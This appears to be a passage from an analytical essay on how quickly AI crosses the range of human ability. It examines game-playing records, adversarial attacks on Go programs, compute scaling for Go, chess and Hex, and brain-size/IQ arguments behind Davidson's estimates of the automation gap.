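For a forecast about paid work, the lowest level at which people get paid seems a better starting point than beginner level, and it favours the shorter estimates of the time to superhuman play. Nobody pays for chess at 800 Elo, and an AI that does a job as badly as someone on their first day hasn't automated it. But a 1-dan Go professional has come through years of competition for very few places, while most jobs take on people with ordinary ability and some training. The right starting point for an ordinary job therefore lies somewhere between the beginner and the professional, and Go programs took more than 45 years to get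 from one to the other.

### When is a program better than people?

AI Impacts also used different standards for the end dates. It required a rating above the best human's in chess, accepted six draws in draughts, and stopped in StarCraft at a win over a player who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The top of the human range can also change. Kasparov's 2851 was the best human rating in 2006, but Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882, and AI Impacts thinks the record would be lower if top players hadn't been able to learn from programs.

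In StarCraft, it is also unclear whether the two sides played on equal terms. Players control dozens of units in real time, so speed can make up for poor strategy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, tried to work out whether AlphaStar won by making better decisions or by acting faster. The raw action counts look fair to MaNa, its human opponent. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270. Over their busiest five seconds, the rates were 495 and 615 actions a minute.

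But MaNa reached that peak early in the game, by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's bursts came during battles, when nearly every action was useful. Korzekwa reviewed 15 replays of professional matches and couldn't say with confidence that any human had managed more than 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, but warned that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics thought.

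AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except the areas the game hides from every player. A human sees one screenful at a time and has to use actions to move the view. DeepMind trained a version with a similar restriction for a live match in January 2019, and MaNa beat it by exploiting its clumsy control of units. That version had only half as much training as the ones that had beaten MaNa, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

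DeepMind later had a more tightly limited version play anonymously on European servers. It placed in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports, but the best humans were still better. If the range of human ability ends at the best human playing under similar conditions, AI had not fully crossed it in 2019.

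Medical images raise a similar doubt about whether one good result is enough, since an algorithm can pass experts on one set of images and fall behind on another. The Google system that marks the end of Johnson's crossing matched eight ophthalmologists in 2016. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans. Individual algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

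### How people still beat superhuman Go programs

After AlphaGo's 60 straight wins, the British Go Association wrote that there was "no longer any doubt" that computers played Go better than humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

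Wang and colleagues report that human experts have learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat many of the top programs consistently. Gailly had done much the same to HandTalk more than twenty years earlier, though HandTalk was far from superhuman.

Efforts to fix the weakness have had only partial success. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new version of the attack still beat the resulting network, from December 2023, in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. The paper also describes an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. A program built on a different type of neural network remained vulnerable to the original attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Even after many rounds of training against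 new attacks, the defended program lost 90% of games to another variant.

These attacks have become harder for people to carry out by themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the original attack, beat the December 2023 network in March 2024, but only when its search was limited to one position per move. The gift attack requires more precision as KataGo searches further, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as difficult for humans to learn.

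The title of the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is right if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably win, but 2017 is still a sensible date if it means beating the best players in ordinary games. The attacks weaken one of Grace's arguments for that date. Three wins over Ke Jie are too few to show that AlphaGo was better overall, so Grace added that a newer version beat the May 2017 version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. That reasoning assumes that all players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, but the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacking program. The 2017 date still holds mainly because of AlphaGo's 60 other wins against people.

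### How the choice of skills affects the record

Board games have exact rules and a clear result, so a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford and learn from every game. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and overtook the earlier versions of AlphaGo in 40 days. Few jobs allow practice on that scale. As Korzekwa points out, driving has no simple way to win or lose, and nobody has a clear measure of a good novel. Researchers did not pick these skills at random, and if they favoured games because machines could learn them, the record overstates how fast AI would improve at other work.

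Other aspects of how the tasks were chosen make AI look slower. StarCraft II became a target largely because it was popular and hard for AI. The best human players of popular games are also unusually good, since thousands of people devote their lives to these games. By contrast, the person who set AI Impacts' top human score on ImageNet, an error rate of 5.1%, had practised on a few hundred images. Someone with a lifetime of training might have scored much better, and AI might then have taken longer to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats roughly the same 5.1% as average human performance and sets the superhuman level at half that error rate, which moves the date AI became superhuman from 2015 to 2017.

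The list also leaves out every skill at which AI is still between the worst and best humans, because we don't yet know how long those crossings will take. Some of the longest crossings are therefore missing. Even a finished crossing is hard to date when the skill has no agreed score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 14 years for summarising texts, from beginner level in 2005 to average in 2019. But the 2005 program copied out important sentences and the 2019 one wrote its own, so they weren't doing quite the same task. AI Impacts' cases are good evidence that a crossing can take decades, but not of how often it does.

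### Why years are a poor unit

The time AI takes to pass from amateur to superhuman play depends on both how difficult the improvement is and how quickly developers make progress. In Go, their pace depended on faster computers, better algorithms and the number of people working on the problem. Grace's 2013 survey found that Go programs gained about one stone a year, and that hardware and algorithms had contributed roughly equally to progress in chess and Go.

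The relative contributions of hardware and algorithms kept changing. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that processors kept doubling in speed every two years between about 2000 and 2006, but Go programs could hardly use the extra speed. Monte Carlo tree search removed that obstacle because it can spread its simulations over as many processors as are available. So for several of the years Go programs took to pass from amateur to superhuman play, progress depended on finding a better algorithm.

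In other years, hardly anyone worked on the problem. A few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, and even Zen and Crazy Stone were the work of one or two people. Large companies joined only at the very end. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on two-core laptops. Less than a year later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors, as well as graphics chips, to beat Fan Hui. StarCraft had a similar history. DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016, so DeepMind's public effort covers only about two of the 21 years. According to DeepMind (2019), its first agent, which learned by copying human games, already beat an opponent at "around gold level for a human player" in 95% of games.

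The increase in effective compute that AI needed to pass from amateur to superhuman play would be a better guide for forecasters than the number of years it took. If computers double in speed every two years, they improve by 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and if better algorithms add the same again, effective compute grows by 0.3 OOMs a year. At that rate, an increase of 9 OOMs takes 30 years. At 1.2 OOMs a year, which is close to the recent pace for leading language models, the same increase takes only seven and a half years. A forecaster who assumes 30 years is therefore implicitly assuming that computers, algorithms and budgets will grow as slowly as they did for Go.

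## How much more computing power did it take to cross the human range in Go and chess?

Davidson estimated that a Go program needs only 1 to 3 OOMs more training compute to get from intermediate amateur level to that of the world's best player. In practice, Go programs took decades to improve that much, while their computers became billions of times more powerful. Both can be true because Davidson assumed that the developer already has a very good algorithm and only needs to run it for longer. Even on that assumption, the estimate is probably one or two OOMs too low.

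### Davidson's calculation for Go

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divided the width of the human range by the rate at which training raises a program's rating:

**doublings of training compute = width of the range in Elo ÷ Elo gained per doubling**

He estimated that the human range in Go is about 2,800 Elo wide, from about 1,000 to the top player's rating of about 3,800. He also estimated that each doubling of computing power adds 300 to 700 Elo, based on graphs in DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero.

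Gaining 2,800 Elo takes 4 doublings of computing power at 700 Elo per doubling, or a little over 9 at 300 Elo per doubling. Each doubling is 0.3 OOMs, so the total is between 1.2 and 2.8 OOMs, which Davidson rounded to 1 to 3.

He then moved the start of the range to roughly the lowest level at which people get paid. Professional ratings in Go begin at about 2,700, and he started at 2,400, the level of an advanced amateur. That leaves a range of 1,400 Elo, which takes about 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs to cross. At the recent pace for language models, about 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would cross it in 5 to 15 months.

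The width of the human range in Go is fairly well established because so many players have ratings. The rating gain per doubling of computing power is much harder to establish, and the AlphaGo Zero graphs are not a good source for it.

### What the AlphaGo Zero graphs measure

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network learns to imitate the search, which improves later searches.

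DeepMind's graphs plot AlphaGo Zero's rating against hours of training. If the hardware stays the same, twice the hours means twice the compute. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The first AlphaGo Zero network levelled off at a little over 4,000 Elo. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that a larger one, which DeepMind trained for 40 days, peaked at 5,185.

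Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, separately read one of these graphs in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* The program went from about 2,400 Elo at hour 15, around the level of the 1,000th best human, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human. That is a gain of 1,600 Elo for 2.7 times the compute, or more than 1,100 Elo per doubling. At that rate, crossing Davidson's professional range of 1,400 Elo would take less than half an OOM of compute.

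Greenblatt doesn't trust this result. A forecaster wants to know the least compute needed to produce a program rated 2,400 and the least needed to produce one rated 4,000. The graph instead shows one program at two points in a run that DeepMind set up to produce the strongest player at the end. A run designed to finish at hour 15 could have produced a stronger program by then.

One cause is the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes in response to each batch of games. Developers usually keep it high for most of a run and cut it towards the end, when smaller adjustments make the network stronger. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) describes a 19-day training run for KataGo in which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value after about 17.5 days. Anyone who compared day 10 with day 19 would attribute some of the gain from this cut to the extra compute.

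Network size also matters, because a large network uses more compute from the first hour, when a small one would learn just as well. Wu started KataGo with a small network and moved to a larger one three times. By Wu's rough formula, the first network needed about a 24th as much compute per position as the last. AlphaGo Zero's network stayed the same size throughout. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a smaller network could have reached 2,400 Elo with a tenth of the compute AlphaGo Zero had used by hour 15. The climb from 2,400 to 4,000 would then take 1.4 OOMs rather than 0.4. Greenblatt points out that the larger AlphaGo Zero network seems to have needed more compute than the smaller one to reach both levels, which suggests that size makes a substantial difference.

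At the top of the graph, the error goes the other way. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, observe that AlphaGo Zero hardly improved late in training. If the patterns they found in simpler games also hold for Go, its network was too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it, perhaps by as much as two orders of magnitude. A graph of a single run therefore understates the compute needed for progress in the middle and overstates it at the end. Davidson's 300 to 700 Elo per doubling falls between the slopes of the steep and flat parts, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

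The ratings also include the benefit of searching during a game. Without search, the large network's rating after 40 days of training is 3,055 instead of 5,185. That is well within the professional range but far below the best humans. Greenblatt thinks each OOM of training might add closer to one SD of human ability without search, compared with two to four SDs with it.

### What happens when researchers train many programs

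A better method is to train many programs of different sizes for different lengths of time and pick the strongest one at each level of compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of these programs and rated them using about 700 million games.

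Each run followed an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first, then a steep climb, then a plateau. The line through the best programs was much less steep than the climbs in individual runs, and its slope was the same on every size of board. It rose by 500 Elo for each OOM of training compute (about 150 per doubling), which is half of Davidson's lowest figure. At that rate, 2,800 Elo takes 5.6 OOMs and 1,400 takes 2.8.

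Neumann and Gros trained well over a thousand programs to play Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making lines. They summarise the results with a formula for the share of points that player *i* can expect to win against player *j*:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + (*Cⱼ* / *Cᵢ*)^α)**

Here *Cᵢ* and *Cⱼ* are the two players' training compute, and α determines how much an advantage in compute adds to a player's Elo. Each OOM adds 400 × α Elo. In both games α was 0.55, so an OOM added 220 Elo, and a program with ten times its opponent's compute could expect about 78% of the points. In Jones's results α is about 1.3, so the same advantage would give it about 95%. Neumann and Gros don't know why the figures differ. The cause could be the games themselves, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. They also left most of their settings untuned, and they consider the existence of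 the pattern more important than the exact value of α.

At 220 Elo per OOM, 2,800 Elo would take 12.7 OOMs, but this figure means very little for Go. The weakest Connect Four program they trained was only about 1,200 Elo below perfect play, so their programs could not have spanned 2,800 Elo. Hex is closer to Go, but an AlphaZero program can learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 board in three hours on one graphics card. Jones showed that results from small boards predict results on slightly larger ones, but nobody has shown that they predict results for a different and far more complex game.

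KataGo provides some evidence from Go itself. Wu compared the full program with versions that each lacked one of six improvements. One version lacked the improvement that lets the network combine information from the whole board, and it was 176 Elo weaker after the same amount of training. The full program had reached that lower rating with about 60% of the compute, so its last 1.6-fold increase in compute added 176 Elo, or about 860 per tenfold increase. The other five comparisons give between 550 and 870.

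The programs in these tests were about as strong as human professionals, which is the right part of the range for Davidson's second calculation. KataGo's network also grew during training, which avoids some of the problems with AlphaGo Zero's. But each comparison covers less than 200 Elo, and all rely on the same run of the full program.

| Evidence | Game | Elo gained per OOM of training | OOMs for 1,400 Elo | OOMs for 2,800 Elo |
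|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, one run | Go | About 3,800 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Davidson, several graphs | Go | 1,000–2,300 | 0.6–1.4 | 1.2–2.8 |
| Calculated from Wu | Go | 550–870 | 1.6–2.6 | 3.2–5.1 |
| Jones | Hex | 500 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 6.4 | 12.7 |

The KataGo and Hex figures seem the most reliable. They suggest that going from just below professional level to the best in the world takes about 1.5 to 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly twice Davidson's estimate or more. They also suggest that crossing the full 2,800 Elo takes 3 to 6 OOMs, but this is less certain because it assumes weak programs gain no more from extra compute than strong ones do.

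### Computing power used during play

A program can also get stronger by searching longer before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that one version of KataGo has a rating of about 2,738 without search, similar to a weak professional. Examining 8 positions per move raises its rating to about 3,063, enough for the world's top 500. KataGo becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 positions, and at 512 its rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. Between 8 and 512 positions, each doubling of search adds about 240 Elo. So KataGo can cross the entire professional range with about 2 OOMs more computing during play and no further training.

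Training and search can partly replace each other. In 9×9 Hex, Jones found that a program with 10 times the training could play equally well with about a 15th of the search. This surprised him at first, because a little extra search takes far less computing power than extra training. He suggests the reason is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

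Davidson's gap refers to training compute, so most of the history of computer chess is hard to use. Deep Blue and the programs before it had almost no training in the modern sense. People wrote and adjusted the rules for judging a position, and the computer did its calculations during the game. AlphaZero instead did most of its computing in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its practice games, and that after four hours it was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In matches, AlphaZero ran on four chips and examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

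For conventional chess programs, the natural measurement is therefore the Elo gained from each doubling of search. Chess hobbyists have measured this by playing an engine against a copy of itself with half as much search. With Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move was worth 303 Elo. Going from 256,000 to 512,000 was worth 134, and going from 2 million to 4 million was worth 79. Similar tests with Stockfish 8 showed the same pattern, with gains of about 300 Elo per doubling at very low speeds and about 30 at the highest.

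If the fastest version of Houdini had a rating of about 3,200, it would play at the level of an average player (1500) with about 3,300 positions per move, at professional level (2200) with about 22,000, and at Kasparov's level (2851) with about 370,000. Going from average to champion would take about 2 orders of magnitude more search, and from professional to champion about 1.2. These figures are rough because the 3,200 is an assumption, and because matches between two copies of one engine tend to exaggerate how much stronger the faster copy would be against other opponents. Silver and colleagues also point out that an Elo point doesn't mean quite the same thing in chess as in Go, because the many draws between strong chess players reduce the differences between their ratings.

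Chess programs from different decades gained much less from faster computers than Houdini does. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that, in programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo, or 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo per tenfold increase when it planned its hardware. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, going from average to champion takes 5.6 OOMs, nearly three times the figure for Houdini, and going from beginner to champion takes 8.5.

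Their result for Go is almost identical, at 246 Elo per tenfold increase. This is a little surprising, since they estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. At 246 Elo per OOM, Davidson's range of 2,800 Elo would take more than 11 OOMs. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that the computing power used by Go programs grew by about 11 OOMs after 1990. That figure seems to describe the extremes, since the trend they report, a doubling every year, would give only 8 or 9 OOMs over the same period.

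### How decades of progress fit with 1 to 3 OOMs

Most of the difference between the 11 OOMs in the historical record and the 1 to 3 OOMs that Davidson took from AlphaGo Zero probably comes from the algorithms. Davidson's calculation keeps one algorithm fixed, which researchers found only at the end of that history. The historical figures cover dozens of programs, most of which used their computing power much less efficiently. Part of the difference also comes from comparing computing power used in play with computing power used in training, and part from the problems with reading single training runs.

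Suppose, for illustration, that an old algorithm gains 60 Elo from each doubling of compute and a new one gains 240. Covering 1,400 Elo takes about 23 doublings, or 7 OOMs, with the old algorithm, and fewer than 6 doublings, or 1.8 OOMs, with the new one. If computers double in speed every two years and budgets stay the same, that takes about 47 years with the old algorithm and 12 with the new one. Someone who saw only the new algorithm's training curve couldn't tell how long people had spent looking for the algorithm.

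Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing power needed to play chess at a given level. Houdini plays at Deep Blue's level when it examines 370,000 positions. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it got through that many in about two milliseconds, but it needed its full thinking time to play at that level. Deep Blue's chips did less work on each position, so the comparison overstates Houdini's advantage, but the difference is far too large for that to be the whole explanation. Thompson and colleagues also mention that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, three years before Deep Blue's victory. They nevertheless attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power. Computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a correlation between strength and computing power can't cleanly separate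 their effects. In Go, computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation, which leaves more room for differences between algorithms.

Some algorithms may never cross the human range, however much computing power they get. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, before AlphaGo, programs that relied on tree search with random simulations had stalled below professional strength. For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained a network to imitate the moves of strong human players. It levelled off at about 3,500 Elo after 40 hours, as *Neural Networks for Chess* describes, while AlphaGo Zero continued past 4,000. The best humans are at about 3,800, a level the imitating network would not have reached with more hours of the same training.

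Algorithms continued to improve after AlphaGo Zero. Within about two years, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about 50 times less training compute. This reduction of 1.7 OOMs is as large as the increase that seems to be needed to cross the whole professional range. Only a small part of it came from adjustments specific to Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program to roughly AlphaGo's level in five months on seven consumer graphics cards, without using search during training.

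This makes it hard to convert OOMs into years. Go programs were at about the level of an intermediate amateur in the 1990s, so they took 20 to 25 years to cross the range that Davidson measured. Their computing power grew by about 0.3 OOMs a year, not counting better algorithms. At that rate, Davidson's 1 to 3 OOMs would take 3 to 10 years, which is far too short. The higher estimate of 3 to 6 OOMs gives 10 to 20 years, which is closer, but counting algorithmic progress would shorten it again.

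The division fails because an OOM of extra computing did much less for a 1990s Go program than it did for AlphaGo Zero. A gap measured with a late algorithm gives the right number of years only if developers have that algorithm from the start. Davidson's estimate for the whole economy uses 2020 algorithms as its baseline, so the same condition applies. If AI that can do a fifth of paid work already uses methods that will also work for the rest, a few OOMs may be enough, and developers can buy those quickly. If progress with those methods levels off partway, as it did with tree search in Go, the time also depends on how soon someone finds better ones.

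## What do differences in brain size say about the gap?

People with larger brains get slightly higher IQ scores on average. Their brains share one design and differ in size, a little like AI models that use the same algorithm at different scales. Davidson used this comparison to estimate how much more compute separates an AI that can do some jobs from one that can do nearly all of them. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 2 OOMs, well below the overall best guess of 4. At the recent pace of about 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would cross a gap of that size in 5 to 20 months.

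### From brain volume to training compute

Davidson took most of the reasoning from a document by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *Takeoff speeds report* goes through it in these steps:

1. A brain with 10% more volume goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Davidson arrived at this figure after a few hours of looking at published studies.
2. A 10% larger brain does about 10% more computing per second. Across primates, the numbers of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) are roughly proportional to brain volume.
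3. Making an AI model 10% larger improves it as much as 10% more computing improves a human brain.
4. It takes ln(10)/ln(1.1), or about 24, increases of 10% to make something ten times larger. At 4.5 points each, a tenfold larger model gains about 110 IQ points.
5. A gain of 110 points covers the distance from an IQ of 45 to an IQ of 155. Davidson's intuition was that an AI at the bottom of that span could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks and an AI at the top could do practically all of them.

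The last step is to convert model size into training compute. A model with twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about twice as much compute to process each piece of data. Developers get the best results if they also train it on about twice as much data, so training takes about four times as much compute. Training compute therefore grows with the square of model size, and a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much, or 2 OOMs.

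Davidson gave two reasons why the gap could be smaller. People with larger brains don't live through more experience, so a tenfold larger human brain would use only ten times as much computing to learn. If AI training works the same way, compute grows in proportion to size and the gap is 1 OOM. The IQ span could also be narrower. These are the four combinations:

| IQ span | Compute grows with the square of size | Compute grows in proportion to size |
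|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 70 to 125 | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

The narrower span is hard to reconcile with the definition of full automation. About one person in 21 has an IQ above 125, presumably including many of the people in the most demanding jobs. An AI that stopped at an IQ of 125 would probably not match them.

### Greenblatt's version

In the Redwood Research post that discusses AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt does a similar calculation in standard deviations. One SD of brain size is about 12% of brain volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 20 increases of 12%, which adds up to 6 SDs of IQ. So each OOM of training compute corresponds to 6 SDs if compute grows in proportion to brain size, and 3 SDs if it grows with the square of brain size.

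Davidson's span of 110 IQ points is 7.3 SDs, which would take 1.2 or 2.4 OOMs at Greenblatt's rates, compared with Davidson's 1 or 2. The two calculations use almost the same inputs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both use a gain of 4.5 IQ points (0.3 SDs), but Davidson gets it from 10% more brain volume and Greenblatt from 12%, which accounts for the whole difference between their results. Greenblatt gives the result little weight, partly because language models seem to have improved by only about 1 SD per OOM.

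The two writers disagree about what a larger brain contains. Greenblatt suggests that synapses may increase faster than volume, because each neuron has more neighbours to connect to. If the number of synapses grew with the square of volume, an OOM of compute would add only 3 SDs, even without extra data. Davidson cites a study of 94 human brains in which an 85% increase in volume came with only 61% more neurons. On that evidence, 10% more compute adds about 5.8 IQ points rather than 4.5, and the gap shrinks from 2 OOMs to about 1.6 OOMs. Davidson left this adjustment out of the main estimate and warned that it might contain a mathematical mistake.

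### Chimpanzees and rats

Differences between species are much larger than differences between people, so they at least cover the right range of sizes. Human brains have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains. Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software", meaning improvements in how the brain works and learns. Together, these factors make the human brain about ten times as powerful as a chimpanzee's, which comes to 2 OOMs of training compute if compute grows with the square of size. Davidson also compared the total computation each brain does while learning. Humans and chimpanzees learn for about equally long, so this method gives a difference of only 1 OOM.

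Rat brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as human brains, and Davidson put the difference at a factor of 1,000 after allowing for software. Squaring that factor gives a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Counting the computing done during childhood instead gives 4.5 OOMs, because human childhood is about 30 times as long as a rat's, and 1,000 times 30 is about 10^4.5.

These figures measure the distance from each animal to a human, which equals the automation gap only if a machine with that animal's abilities could do about 20% of the world's paid cognitive work. If a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities could do only 2%, the 20% mark would lie somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, and the gap would be smaller than the estimate. Davidson thought it was "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, but found the chimpanzee comparison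 more plausible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work accepted that the animal evidence deserved some weight but described this part of it as "basically just guessing".

The allowance for software is another guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In *New report*, the 2013 summary of a longer paper, Yudkowsky argues that hominid brains probably grew because better wiring had made extra size more useful. If better wiring was worth a factor of 30 rather than 3, the human brain would be about 100 times as powerful as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson's first method would give 4 OOMs instead of 2.

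### How strongly brain volume and IQ are related

The human estimate at least starts from a much-measured correlation, the one between brain volume and IQ. A correlation of 1 would mean that brain volume predicts IQ perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. The first brain-scan study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, but later work has found much lower figures. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24.

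Earlier analyses of this kind put the correlation at 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31, although they drew on overlapping studies. To see how much the result depends on the method, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with many rules for choosing studies and combining their results. The most extreme versions gave 0.10 and 0.37, but three quarters of the reasonable ones gave no more than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers had selectively reported stronger results, so even an estimate of 0.24 may be slightly too high.

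A single large sample avoids some of these problems. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used scans and cognitive tests from a British health study and found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence, after adjusting for age and sex. Brain volume averaged about 1,168 cubic centimetres, with an SD of 111, or 9.5% of the average.

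With a correlation *r* and an SD of 9.5%, the gain from a tenfold larger brain is:

**IQ points = 15 × *r* × ln(10) / ln(1.095)**

One SD of volume is worth 15 × *r* points, and a tenfold increase contains about 25 increases of 9.5%. Davidson's span of 110 points then gives these gaps:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | IQ points from a tenfold larger brain | Gap if compute grows in proportion to size | Gap if compute grows with the square |
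|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Highest in Pietschnig and colleagues | 141 | 0.8 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| 0.276 | Cox and colleagues | 105 | 1.0 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs |
| 0.24 | Main result of Pietschnig and colleagues | 91 | 1.2 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 0.10 | Lowest in Pietschnig and colleagues | 38 | 2.9 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs |

Davidson's figure of 4.5 points per 10% therefore describes the correlation well. It's a little higher than the best recent estimates, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

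### Does a larger brain make people more intelligent?

The calculation works only if the extra brain volume causes the higher scores. If something else causes both, making a brain or a model larger may improve performance much less than the correlation suggests.

Ageing may explain part of the correlation between brain size and test scores, since both decline in old age. The people in the British sample were aged 44 to 81. Adjusting for age removes the average difference between 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but not the difference between two 70-year-olds whose brains have shrunk at different rates. Cox and colleagues found that several measures of brain structure together accounted for 13.6% of the variation in intelligence among older participants, compared with 5.4% among the middle-aged. This is what we'd expect if some of the relationship comes from decline. Enlarging an AI model doesn't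 reverse a decline, so that part of the correlation shouldn't count.

Families could also produce the correlation between brain size and intelligence, because some parents may pass on both larger brains and better schooling. Researchers can test this by checking whether the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher score. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, the correlation among 36 pairs of siblings was essentially zero, but so few pairs can't reliably detect a weak relationship. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.18 within families in a sample of 1,022 people. In another sample of 2,698 people, the correlation between intelligence and head circumference was 0.19.

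The relationship still holds within families, but it is weaker. The figure of 0.18 includes a correction for measurement error, which usually raises a correlation. With 0.18 in the formula, a tenfold larger brain gains about 69 IQ points and the gap becomes 1.6 or 3.2 OOMs. This calculation assumes that siblings are more alike than strangers to about the same degree in brain size and in IQ.

Comparing siblings doesn't rule out genes that affect the brain in several ways. Siblings inherit different harmful mutations, and a mutation that makes a brain smaller may also make it work worse for other reasons. Greenblatt mentions both this and ageing as reasons why 6 SDs per OOM may be too high. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* lists 92 genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence. Most of them are involved in regulating cell growth, so they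 could easily change more than the size of the brain.

Genetic data also let researchers test which trait causes the other. If brain size affects intelligence, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ a little. But a variant could raise IQ in some other way, without enlarging the brain. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction.

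Lee and Morris conclude that the relationship is "probably causal", but add that the pattern weakens when larger studies include more genetic variants, and that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. Other genetic studies suggest that causation runs both ways. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of the brain's surface area on intelligence at 0.13 and the effect of intelligence on surface area at 0.31, although the second figure is much less precise. If some of the correlation comes from intelligence affecting the brain, extra size raises intelligence less than Davidson assumed.

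Larger brains probably make people somewhat more intelligent, but by less than the overall correlation implies. Correcting for this widens the gap, perhaps from 2 OOMs to 3 or a little more if compute grows with the square of brain size.

### From ten percent to tenfold

Brain sizes differ too little among people to show what a tenfold increase would do. If brain volumes in the British sample follow a normal distribution, about 95% of people fall between roughly 950 and 1,390 cubic centimetres. The top of that range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, a difference of about a sixth of an OOM. Davidson's calculation extends the trend over a full OOM, to a brain of nearly 12 litres.

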